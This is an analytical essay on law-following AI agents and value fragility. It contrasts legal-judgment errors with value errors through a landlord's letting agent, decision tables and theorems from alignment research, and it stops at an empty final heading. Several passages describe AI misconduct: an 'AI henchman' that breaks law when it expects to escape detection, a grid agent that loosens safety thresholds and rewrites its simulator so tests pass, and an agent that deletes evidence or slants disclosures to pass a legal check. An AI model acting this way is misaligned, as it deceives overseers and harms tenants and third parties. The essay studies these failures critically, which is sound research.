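# Whether errors in legal judgment by AI agents fail more gracefully than errors in values

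## Intent, values and law as targets for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. These actions include sending messages, moving money, writing and running code, and dealing with other people online. Most such systems now run on large language models. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make these systems act within a chosen set of norms, and people in the field disagree about which norms to choose.

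One proposal, which legal scholars have done much to develop, is that an AI agent should serve its principal but refuse to break the law, even under orders. An old worry is that law is a large and untidy body of norms, and the difficulty of getting such norms into a machine is much of what made alignment look hard in the first place. A possible answer is that a machine can get the law somewhat wrong without disaster, because courts correct legal mistakes and the law forgives many honest ones, whereas there is no comparable safeguard for a machine that gets values somewhat wrong. The strength of this answer depends on the kind of mistake and on what counts as a disaster.

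### Three kinds of alignment, and value loading

Intent alignment means that an AI agent reliably tries to do what its principal intends, including what the principal never spelled out. A landlord who tells an agent to fill an empty flat quickly does not want it to let the flat for nothing. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes the principal's intent as the most basic norm to which developers could align an agent, and adds that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this alignment. Intent alignment places no limits on what the principal may want, so an intent-aligned agent that works for a swindler will help with the swindle.

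An AI agent is value-aligned if it respects moral constraints or goals that its principal cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the developer usually chooses these constraints. As an example of the friction this causes, they cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and declined to draw a white couple while it drew couples of other races. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

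A law-following AI is an AI agent whose developers design it to refuse illegal orders and illegal means while it otherwise serves its principal. If a landlord asks it to forge an inspection report, it should refuse the order. If she asks it to collect overdue rent, it can accept, but it should not hack the tenant's bank account, even if that is the quickest way to get the money. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge, presents the idea as an alternative to value alignment and a complement to intent alignment. Its proponents do not ask for perfect obedience to every statute. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more that an agent refrains from murder, or follows the constitution when it acts for a government, than that it never jaywalks.

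Value loading means getting an AI system to act on a complex normative standard, which can be a legal code as well as a morality. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides alignment into a normative problem, specifying the values a system should have, and a technical one, making the system give effect to them. Value loading needs some answer to both. In practice, developers write a specification, have people or other AI systems grade a model's outputs against it, and adjust the model until the outputs score well. The specification may leave out something its writers care about, and the trained model may match the specification on the graded cases but depart from it elsewhere. The results so far are mixed. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which models flatter their users, leak private information and sometimes conceal their own misalignment.

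O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can read and reason about statutes and cases in ordinary language with some reliability, which makes obsolete the older idea among legal scholars that building law-abiding machines meant translating statutes into program code, one rule at a time. They note in the workshop proceedings how quickly models have improved. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and a later OpenAI model, o3, earned several A+ grades. But a model that can pass an exam on fraud can still commit fraud. Better reading by itself also gives law no special advantage over other targets, because a system that understands a housing statute can presumably also understand a moral treatise or its principal's emails.

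### How the old difficulty returns

O'Keefe and colleagues report that alignment researchers generally assume intent alignment is easier to achieve than value alignment. This assumption rests more on argument than on measurement, but it is plausible. A landlord can tell an agent what she wants done about a leaking boiler more easily than anyone can convey the whole of morality, and the agent can ask her.

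Intent alignment alone, however, does not stop the swindler's agent from helping him swindle. If developers add a duty to obey the law, the agent must find out what housing, contract, data protection and criminal law require, and act accordingly. Kolt and colleagues list some of the choices its designers must make beforehand: whether to apply the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is; which areas of law to include; whether to read statutes by their text or by their purpose; and how strong an assurance of compliance to require. So a designer who settled for intent alignment because morality was too complex to build in seems to face the same problem with law.

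Defenders of law-following AI can reply that law is the easier of the two standards. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues credit law with four advantages over extralegal morality: legitimacy, authoritative sources, precision, and established procedures for resolving disputes. (The economist Robin Hanson had argued earlier, on somewhat different grounds, that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than whether they share human values.) A democratic statute's legitimacy is a reason to want agents to obey it, but it doesn't affect what happens when an agent misreads it. Authoritative sources and precise wording should make misreadings rarer. Only the procedures for resolving disputes deal with a misreading that has already happened.

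The other reply, which is the one at issue, is that developers will load law imperfectly but that this is not fatal, because an approximate grasp is good enough for law, though not for values. The claim about values comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that human values are fragile, in the sense that a target with one piece missing could lose nearly everything of worth. The full argument for the comparison does not seem to appear in any single published work and has to be put together from several authors, most of whom were writing about something slightly different.

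The nearest thing to a source for the first half is the closing research agenda of O'Keefe and colleagues. They say they cannot design perfect policy in advance, so they aim for a "minimally viable" one, a phrase they adapt from the software industry's habit of releasing a basic product early and improving it later. Such a policy would prevent some of the worst outcomes from lawless agents without paralysing people who want to experiment with them. They are sure it will be flawed in many ways, but they hope that once it has prevented many of the worst cases, society will have time to fix the remaining problems through the normal judicial and legislative means.

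That claim is more modest than the reply needs. It concerns flaws in a policy, and the reply extends it to the mistakes of individual agents. It also assumes that the policy has already prevented the worst cases, leaving the ordinary legal process to patch only what remains. Kolt and colleagues point out that the target of legal alignment updates "automatically" as legislatures amend statutes and courts reinterpret them. But the agent's conduct changes only if the agent looks up the current law and gives it weight, which requires value loading to have mostly succeeded. An agent that is mistaken about the deposit rule can learn of a new judgment and change course, but the judgment won't correct an agent that never acquired the disposition to comply.

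Errors in values can be patched too. The Gemini images came from a mistake in a value target, and the public noticed, newspapers covered it and Google explained what had gone wrong. None of that required a court. But an image generator is about as easy a case as there is, because it shows its mistakes directly to the people most likely to object. A legal mistake by a chatbot would also be easier to catch than one by an agent with access to bank accounts. A fair comparison of law with morality therefore has to hold fixed how much the agent can do, how fast it acts and who can see what it does.

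### What could be graceful about a failure

Suppose a landlord has an agent manage her forty flats, and the law lets her deduct the cost of damage from a tenant's deposit but not the cost of ordinary wear. The agent takes "damage" to mean any deterioration that costs money to fix, so when a tenant moves out after six years, it deducts 400 euros for repainting faded walls. This is an error of legal judgment, meaning that an agent trying to comply with the law reaches a wrong conclusion about what the law requires.

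The tenant has lost 400 euros, and later tenants will lose similar amounts until somebody objects. The tenant is the first person who could notice, provided the agent sends an itemised statement and he knows or suspects the rule. The landlord can refund the money with interest, but that will not get the tenant his next flat back if he missed out on it because he was short of cash. He will direct his claim at the landlord, who may say she relied in good faith on a system that usually gets these things right.

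People who say such an error fails gracefully could mean any of three things. Bounded loss means a small error in the target causes only a small loss in the outcome. Recoverability means someone can detect the error and stop or repair its effects. Excuse means nobody blames or punishes whoever made the error, whatever the harm. The repainting case has a fair amount of all three, so they are easy to confuse, but with small changes to the story it could have one without the others.

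Suppose the agent overcharges every departing tenant by three euros for cleaning, inside a total that nobody checks. The loss is small but permanent, so it is bounded without being recoverable. Now suppose a company with 200,000 flats uses the agent, and the misreading leads it to withhold whole deposits. If 60,000 tenants leave in a year and the average deposit is 1,000 euros, the company is holding 60 million euros of tenants' money. Because its ledger records every deduction, it can pay everyone back after one adverse ruling. The error is then recoverable for tenants who could afford to wait, but the loss is large until they are repaid.

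Excuse is even less closely tied to the other two. If the landlord took a lawyer's advice before she let the agent withhold a deposit, and the advice was wrong, the tenant might be unable to pay for a new flat and lose his home and then his job. A court might well find that she acted in good faith and impose no penalty, but that would not help the tenant. Conversely, if the statute fines every landlord who returns a deposit late, honest or not, an agent that pays one day late does the tenant almost no harm but still exposes the landlord to a fine.

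The law's leniency towards honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence about the safety of AI agents' legal errors. Leniency concerns how a legal system treats the person who erred, while the worry about AI agents is how their errors affect everyone else. Leniency may help indirectly, since a landlord who expects no punishment for an honest error has less reason to hide it, and a known error is easier to repair. But in that case people are protected because the error can be repaired.

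### Errors of judgment, badly chosen laws and indifference

The same letter deducting 400 euros for repainting could come from an agent with a different fault. Perhaps its designers told it to respect criminal law and the law of fraud but left out housing law, or had it apply the law of the country where its servers are. The agent may then have followed every rule it was given, but its designers chose the set of laws badly. The proposal carries this risk because O'Keefe and colleagues think a duty to obey literally every law may be too burdensome, so somebody has to select which laws the agent must follow.

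Or the agent may know the rule and deduct the money anyway because departing tenants rarely sue, which shows indifference to the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025) calls such an agent an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its principal, cares about legal prohibitions only because of the penalties, and breaks them when it expects to get away with it. A henchman can look law-abiding for long periods, and the paper compares it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit.

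The three agents respond differently when a tribunal rules that repainting after six years is ordinary wear. The agent that misjudged the rule stops making the deduction if it keeps up with the case law. The agent with no housing law in its instructions continues until its designers add some. The henchman now has a better estimate of the risk of being caught, and may keep making the deduction from tenants who have moved abroad. The argument that legal errors fail gracefully applies to the first agent. It applies to the second only to the extent that somebody is watching the designers' choices, and it does not apply to the henchman.

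O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question how anyone could tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable reading of the law or just rationalising. Even an honest agent needs a standard by which its reading can be right or wrong. If it relies on its own considered judgment, it may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Predicting what a court would decide gives it a firmer standard, but some legal questions, especially about what a government may do, are unlikely ever to reach a court. The prediction also has to exclude some facts that would affect the outcome. An agent should not count a tax deduction as lawful because it could hide the evidence or bribe the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the task with that of American federal courts, which sometimes have to guess how a state's highest court would rule and would be wrong to base the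 guess on a judge's known willingness to take bribes.

Some unlawful acts result from none of these faults. *Law-Following AI* would allow an agent to take some legal risks, including actions it judges may be illegal. Suppose the agent estimates a one-in-ten chance that the repainting charge is unlawful, goes ahead, and loses before the tribunal. Its estimate may still have been sound, because agents that make many such estimates soundly will lose about a tenth of the time. A tenant with a single letter cannot tell whether it came from a sound estimate, an honest misreading or a henchman. Someone with a few hundred letters has a better chance of telling, particularly if the mistakes always favour the landlord.

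## The claim that human values are fragile

The belief that a machine with slightly wrong values could ruin everything goes back to *Value is Fragile*, a short essay Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2009. Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. (Metamorals are the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.) He was writing about the whole future of civilisation, and a letting agent with a wrong idea of fairness is a much smaller matter. Whether the thesis applies to such an agent depends on the argument's premises.

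### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky mainly states his conclusion in the essay, saying that a defence would take him back through three quarters of his earlier blog posts, but the premises are clear enough. One premise is that valuable things come about only because a system that has them as goals acts to create them. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the field's standard imaginary example, will not also produce friendship or music.

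Another premise is that human values are peculiar to humans. Variety helps a mind learn, but Yudkowsky argues that most minds built to maximise something would explore only as long as exploring helped them do so, and would then repeat the best thing they had found. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way, and a machine would not come to want it just by being intelligent.

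The essay takes its name from the premise that losing a single value can be enough to ruin the future. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except boredom, and spends eternity replaying one perfect experience. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels as though it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. A third has everything except a concern for subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this case is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss would be fatal, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

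The last premise is that nobody repairs the damage. A mind that lacks a value has no wish to acquire it, and the essay assumes that such minds are in control. Without that assumption, the argument supports a much weaker conclusion. If people still hold power, a machine that keeps replaying one experience is a nuisance they can switch off.

A reference page on LessWrong, the web forum that has hosted much of this debate, illustrates the claim with the analogy that someone who dials nine digits out of ten correctly does not reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to the friend they wanted. The analogy gives no reason to believe the claim, because whether values are like telephone numbers is the point in dispute. Two telephone numbers that differ by a digit usually belong to unconnected people, but a visitor who gets a house number slightly wrong ends up next door, where somebody can probably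 give directions.

### Complexity and fragility

The same LessWrong page defines complexity of value as a separate thesis, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. This means that even the shortest computer program that could produce a full description of them would be long. The page cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake. The list is open-ended and includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, justice, adventure and a good reputation.

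Complexity of value is the claim that the right thing for an AI to do is not simple to encode. An entry titled *complexity of value* distinguishes this from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that AIs do not automatically do the right thing. Orthogonality alone would not make alignment hard, because the right thing might be simple to encode.

Something can be complex without being fragile. A holiday photograph takes millions of bytes to describe, yet people can still recognise it after someone scrambles one pixel in a hundred. A four-digit PIN, by contrast, is simple but fragile, because one wrong digit makes it useless. Law is complex too, so the reply that a rough grasp of it is good enough depends on law being less fragile than values. Showing this requires explaining what makes something fragile.

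### Four goods and a budget of 100

Suppose an agent divides 100 units among health, knowledge, friendship and novelty, with no amount below zero. Suppose the true value of a division is the geometric mean of the four amounts, which is the fourth root of their product. The best division is 25 each, which scores 25. An agent with slightly wrong weights that spends 30, 25, 25 and 20 scores about 24.7. An agent that leaves novelty out of its objective spends a third of the budget on each of the other goods and scores zero, because the product includes the zero spent on novelty.

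Now suppose that value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. The best division is still 25 each, which scores 20, while the agent that ignores novelty scores 17.3. Extra friendship makes up for much of the missing novelty because the goods can substitute for one another under this formula, whereas under the geometric mean they are complements and each is worth little without the rest.

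| Units for health, knowledge, friendship, novelty | Geometric mean | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 30, 25, 25, 20 | 24.7 | 19.9 |
| 31.7, 31.7, 31.7, 5 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 13.8 | 18.2 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |

The rows with 5 units and 1 unit of novelty describe an agent that ignores novelty but has not finished optimising. After it has moved 20 of novelty's 25 units elsewhere, the geometric mean is still 20. After it has moved 24, the mean is 13.8, and moving the last unit reduces it to zero. The same omission can therefore do little damage or destroy all the value, depending on how far the agent optimises. A rule that stopped novelty from falling below 5, which is roughly how law works as a side-constraint, would save four fifths of the value even if the agent cared nothing for novelty.

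The agent in the bottom row values all four goods, with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, but it adds them when it should multiply them. Since a unit of health always scores slightly more than a unit of anything else, the agent spends its whole budget on health. The geometric mean is therefore zero, even though no weight is off by more than 0.01. So an agent can produce a ruinous outcome by mistaking how goods combine as well as by omitting one. Either error has this effect only if the goods are complements and the agent pushes its objective to the limit.

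Human goods are probably a mixture of some whose loss other goods can make up for and some whose loss they can't. Extra leisure can make up for a lower income, but it is hard to think of anything that would make up for nobody being conscious. Yudkowsky's examples are all of the second kind.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem in a general form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They represent a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. Her utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. Because resources are scarce, a state is feasible only if a constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, is at or below zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person wants a robot to improve the world, but can describe fewer than L of the attributes to it. The robot then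 maximizes a proxy utility that depends only on those attributes.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have stopped there.

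That need not be disastrous if the lowest level is tolerable, and their main theorem identifies when it is. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising costs together are typically enough to meet this condition. When it holds, a robot given any proxy that omits an attribute will end at or below any chosen level of utility, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

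The proviso about the floor matters because the theorem implies unlimited losses only if attributes can become unboundedly bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the squares are treated as spending, this is the square-root example in different units. The best state has 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement brings each to about 7.1, and if the other two cannot drop below zero, the total is 14.1. The designer has lost about 30 per cent of the best possible value. That is far from everything, though it could well leave her worse off than before she switched the system on, because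 it started with plenty of diversity and well-being.

They also prove that this problem can be avoided in two ways. In one, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, so each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the best result she can guarantee is zero, by switching it off at once. But if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices one attribute only to benefit another, she can name the attributes where a little more would currently help her most, relative to the resources required. Near the present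 state, any increase in that proxy makes her better off. If the robot cannot move the world out of that range between two revisions, she can repeat the step and keep improving her situation. Combining both remedies makes the process converge on the best feasible state.

As with the Gemini images, none of this correction needs a court. It works for a moral target as long as the agent doesn't interfere and someone checks often enough to keep up with the changes it makes. Courts could add a better way of noticing errors, or someone with the standing to insist on a correction when the principal is happy with the proxy.

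### Whether training leaves values out

The theorem assumes a proxy that leaves something out. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that machine learning makes this kind of mistake. She reads Yudkowsky's essay as showing that value is lost when some of its components are set to zero, and she finds "fragile" an odd word for that, because the result implies little about smaller errors. One could equally call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs hardly ever produces a noseless face. Grace suspects that in 2009 writing values down seemed closer to the actual plan, and that people kept the conclusion after the methods changed.

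She adds that she cannot describe a utility function that is disastrous and yet close enough to a human one for a trained system to end up with it. The agent in the bottom row of the table partly answers that challenge. It values all the right things in nearly the right proportions and is wrong only about how they combine. A trained system might avoid that error, since people's choices show that they want a bit of everything, but a system can go wrong without leaving out any value.

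Grace's analogy is also limited because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent looks for the plan that scores highest. A system can be accurate on typical cases and badly wrong at the extremes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in 2015 that image classifiers would identify unrecognisable pictures as familiar objects with high confidence. Similarly, an agent that searches for whatever its learned idea of goodness scores highest may find a plan that isn't good. Grace mentions a different danger, that training might produce a system which only pretends to share its trainers' goals and whose values could be almost anything. In some experiments, a narrow fault in training has also spread to unrelated behaviour, which is another reason not to assume that errors stay small.

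In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the language model GPT-4 could already judge, about as well as a typical person, whether an outcome described in ordinary language was good. He took this to suggest that specifying human values was a smaller problem than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had claimed. The usual reply is that a system can understand human values without being motivated to act on them. The LessWrong page gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, which need not disagree with anyone about morality. It can know what people call good and have no inclination to pursue it.

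The reply is correct that understanding morality does not make a model good, but Barnett did not claim that it does. He argued only that one old obstacle, producing a usable description of what people value, had turned out to be easier to overcome than expected, which seems right. The remaining obstacles are getting an agent to act on the description and keeping a strong optimiser from finding plans that the describing model wrongly approves. Both also apply to law. The AI henchman is a failure of the first kind, and an agent that needs a legal model's approval can search for a plan that the model misjudges.

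### How hard the agent has to optimise

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the best general argument he has found for fragility, called extremal Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.) Two standards of value, one right and one slightly wrong, may agree closely on ordinary options. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of options, where the agreement breaks down, so the option that scores best on the wrong standard is no better than a random one by the right standard. For someone who sees no value in a random arrangement of matter, that is a total loss. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, and he notes that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement fails.

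In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They contrast this with objectives that judge the agent's actions directly, as a duty to obey the law mostly does. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The upper baseline is what a policy chosen in ignorance would achieve, like that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is what a very capable agent would achieve by pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want. They prove that a fully capable agent stays above the threshold only if its objective contains a minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences.

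That minimum is the product of two factors. The first is 1 divided by the probability of reaching the most attainable outcome, because an objective has to rank many fallback outcomes if the agent probably cannot reach any given one. The second grows as safe outcomes become rarer. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent for an electricity grid gets credit for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch either fault once they saw it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance. They suggest that a safe objective for such an agent might take millions or billions of terabytes.

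The formula gives that result only with extreme inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5 on the paper's scale, a lower baseline of 0.01, and a one-in-a-million chance of attaining the most attainable outcome, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. Describing a single outcome in full may take terabytes, but the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe one, which are few unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is not really how human preferences work. A second theorem relaxes this by letting similar outcomes share a value. The bound then stays high only if whole groups of similar outcomes are about as hard to reach as single ones.

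Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' law. Some combination of objective and limit on the agent's capability will make the agent do better than an ignorant policy, however little information the designer provides, as long as some ignorant policies would turn out better than others. The limit keeps the agent's behaviour close to a harmless default, much as developers keep a language model close to its original version during later training. An imperfect target can therefore be helpful under mild optimisation even if extreme optimisation of the same target would be catastrophic.

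Which of these is closer to real agents is an empirical question. Grace expects commercial pressure to favour systems that pursue goals without maximising anything. Such a system might try to make a shop profitable the way a person would, without ever considering seizing resources to do it. If maximisers are as hard to control as the fragility argument implies, their customers will often notice and prefer systems that are easier to control. She concedes that customers will still accept more goal-seeking than is good for everyone else, because others bear part of the harm.

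### How much power the agent has

Carlsmith points out that the argument from extreme optimisation isn't specific to machines, so it applies to people too. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience endlessly or to live inside an experience machine, and on Yudkowsky's account a future built to their taste would be worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure might find each other's perfect worlds empty. Taken far enough, the argument implies that a person could trust nobody with the future except his present self, because even reading a good book might change his values.

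Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he thinks many people would use unlimited power far better than a paperclip maximiser would. But he concludes from the comparison that much of the alignment problem concerns the balance of power. People with different values already live together, partly through shared norms and partly because none of them is strong enough to remake the world. He warns that a world of many competing AIs could still go badly for humans if none of the AIs cared about people and people had nothing to bargain with. A reader objects in a comment below the essay that adding agents with different values need not make anyone worse off. Population growth adds such agents all the time, and few people think they would be better off with a tenth as many neighbours.

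This condition may be the most important one for the comparison with law. The catastrophic version of the thesis assumes an agent that no one can stop. Courts are useless against such an agent because they depend on the losing party or the police to carry out their orders. If people can still restrain the agent, courts can correct its legal errors, but its developer can also retrain or withdraw it when its values are slightly wrong.

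### How narrow the target is

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take a different approach to the question in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They argue that, on most plausible moral views, only a small share of possible futures comes close to the best that civilisation could achieve. Even a world of abundance and freedom might miss most of the available value because of a single moral mistake, for instance about the treatment of animals or digital minds. Part of their reasoning is that the value of a future may behave like a product of many factors. If so, a civilisation that reaches 80 per cent of the maximum on each of ten factors achieves about 11 per cent of the possible value.

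This supports Yudkowsky's view that value is easy to lose, but it measures the loss against the value of the best possible future. A future with 11 per cent of that value could still be far better than the present, and the people living in it might have no complaints. An agent can fail to bring about a near-best future without harming anyone in a way that a court or a neighbour would recognise. Obedience to law would not bring about a near-best future either, and its advocates don't claim that it would. They need an agent's mistakes to avoid the worst outcomes. An agent with a somewhat wrong moral target may well avoid them too, provided that it does not optimise that target without limit and people can still intervene.

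## Law as a limit on an agent's plans

A law-following AI pursues its principal's aims and uses the law only to rule out some ways of pursuing them, rather than trying to make the world as lawful as possible. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a side-constraint on an otherwise loyal agent. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in the 1970s for limits on what people may do, as opposed to results they should promote. Yudkowsky's argument concerns an agent that searches for whatever scores highest on a faulty set of values. A law-following agent never searches for whatever scores highest on its idea of the law, so a fault in that idea should do less damage.

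### Constraints and goals

Suppose a landlord's agent wrongly believes that all subletting is illegal. If it treats the law as a constraint, it will refuse to arrange a sublet for her, and she may lose a summer's rent. If its goal is to reduce lawbreaking in her building, it will watch who comes and goes, report tenants who have long-term guests and try to evict them. A more capable agent with this goal would do all this more thoroughly, whereas one that treats the law as a constraint would use its extra capability to run the landlord's business, and its mistake would rule out the same few options as before.

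A misreading that permits too much is more dangerous. The agent that mistakes faded walls for damage deducts 400 euros from the deposit because the landlord wants her costs covered. But if a painter charges only 250 euros, the agent has a reason to repaint every flat whenever a tenant leaves. It is maximising the landlord's income, and the misreading has made repainting a source of income. The structural argument therefore establishes only that the agent does not pursue a legal error for its own sake. The agent can still exploit the error to serve the principal's aims, just as it can exploit the lack of a legal minimum for any good that the principal's instructions omit.

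Law also contains duties to act, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) includes these in what a legally aligned agent must respect. A constraint can accommodate them, for instance by ruling out every plan that leaves the heating broken. But an agent can satisfy most prohibitions by doing nothing, which would violate a duty to act. If the agent believes that it must have the boiler repaired today and that nobody may enter the flat without a day's notice, no plan satisfies both requirements. Its designers have to decide what it does in that case. Asking the landlord is a sensible default for a letting agent, but it won't work for a system that has only seconds to act.

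### A threshold for legal risk

An agent is seldom certain whether a plan is legal, so a workable constraint has to allow for doubt, most simply by setting a threshold. Let U(a) be the value of plan a to the principal, p(a) the agent's estimate of the probability that the plan is illegal, and t the highest risk its designers will accept. The agent chooses the plan with the highest U(a) among those for which p(a) is below t. Kolt and colleagues distinguish probabilistic specifications from formal guarantees, and a threshold provides the weaker, probabilistic kind of assurance.

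Suppose a tenant owes two months' rent. The agent could offer him instalments, add a late fee that the lease may not allow, or change the locks until he pays. The table gives invented figures for the three plans. Its last two columns compare the plans for an agent that has no threshold and instead subtracts the expected cost of a fine.

| Plan | Value to landlord (euros) | Probability illegal | Value less expected fine, if the fine is 2,000 | Value less expected fine, if the fine is 20,000 |
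|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer instalments | 600 | 1% | 580 | 400 |
| Add a late fee | 900 | 8% | 740 | −700 |
| Change the locks | 3,000 | 97% | 1,060 | −16,400 |

With a threshold of 5 per cent, the agent offers instalments, and with 10 per cent it adds the fee. The agent that only weighs fines changes the locks if the fine is 2,000 euros. A fine of 20,000 euros deters it, but a large enough profit would outweigh any fixed fine.

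Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, sketched a procedure that combines the two methods. The agent rejects an action that is clearly illegal and goes ahead with one that raises no legal doubt. If an action may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information, without slanting it, to a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or an automated legal expert. The Counselor estimates the legal consequences, and the agent weighs them against the benefit to its principal. In the example, the procedure rules out changing the locks as clearly illegal. It would allow the late fee if the Counselor expected a fine of 2,000 euros, because 740 is more than 580.

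So this procedure applies a true side-constraint only to clearly illegal plans. It penalises doubtful plans, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. O'Keefe accepts this compromise because he thinks an agent that minimised its legal non-compliance would be too cautious to be useful. He suggests weighting legal risks heavily enough to keep them at an acceptable level. The later article by O'Keefe and colleagues gives two more reasons for tolerating some legal risk: it is often hard to predict how a law will apply, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

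Neither text sets a figure for the threshold. It should fall as the possible offence becomes more serious, because a 5 per cent risk of charging an improper late fee is tolerable but a 5 per cent risk of killing someone is not. The threshold also has to apply to the whole plan. Otherwise, an agent could split a scheme into 20 steps, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being illegal. Every step would be under a 5 per cent threshold, but the chance that at least one was illegal would be 56 per cent.

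### Predicting what a court would decide

The agent could base its estimate on its own reading of the law, which may be eccentric, or on a prediction of how a court would rule. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer for certain acts. He advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences, which is also how an AI henchman would see it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person uses the rules to guide and judge conduct, whether or not he thinks them morally good. But they point out that Holmes's theory could be wrong about what law is and still help someone decide how to act when the law is uncertain.

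Designers who use legal predictions to limit an agent's plans have to be careful about what the agent predicts. If it predicts only the chance of losing a case, destroying evidence can make an action count as more lawful. Suppose a landlord's agent may charge a tenant for repainting only if the chance of losing a case over it is below 5 per cent. A tribunal that saw all the evidence would be 90 per cent likely to reject the charge, but only one tenant in 20 would bring a claim, so the chance of losing is 4.5 per cent and the charge is allowed. If the agent deletes the photographs taken when the tenant moved in, and this cuts the tribunal's likelihood of rejecting the charge to 30 per cent, the chance of losing falls to 1.5 per cent.

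The prediction should therefore be the probability that an honest tribunal with all the evidence would reject the charge if the dispute came before it. That probability is 90 per cent, however rarely tenants sue and whatever the agent deletes. The same condition excludes the effects of bribes, perjury and presidential pardons, as O'Keefe and colleagues require.

*Law-Following AI 1* goes further: its Counselor imagines a dispute in which everyone knows all the relevant facts and neither side has better lawyers. This prevents an agent from treating a charge as legal because it could out-argue the tenant. But the more ideal the imagined court, the less it resembles any real one, and a prediction about a perfect court that never sits is hard to tell apart from the agent's own opinion. A reasonable compromise might be to predict how the actual local courts would rule, assuming only that the judges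 are honest and the evidence is complete. Even then, past judgments are an imperfect guide because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings, judges often intentionally leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions.

The Counselor also depends on what the agent chooses to disclose. If an unfavourable answer would block a profitable plan, the agent has a reason to call the work "restoration" and omit that the tenant lived there for six years. O'Keefe recognised this in 2022 and linked it to the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to report honestly what they know. Putting the Counselor inside the agent would not remove the incentive, because the same system would then both prepare and answer the question.

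### False permission and false refusal

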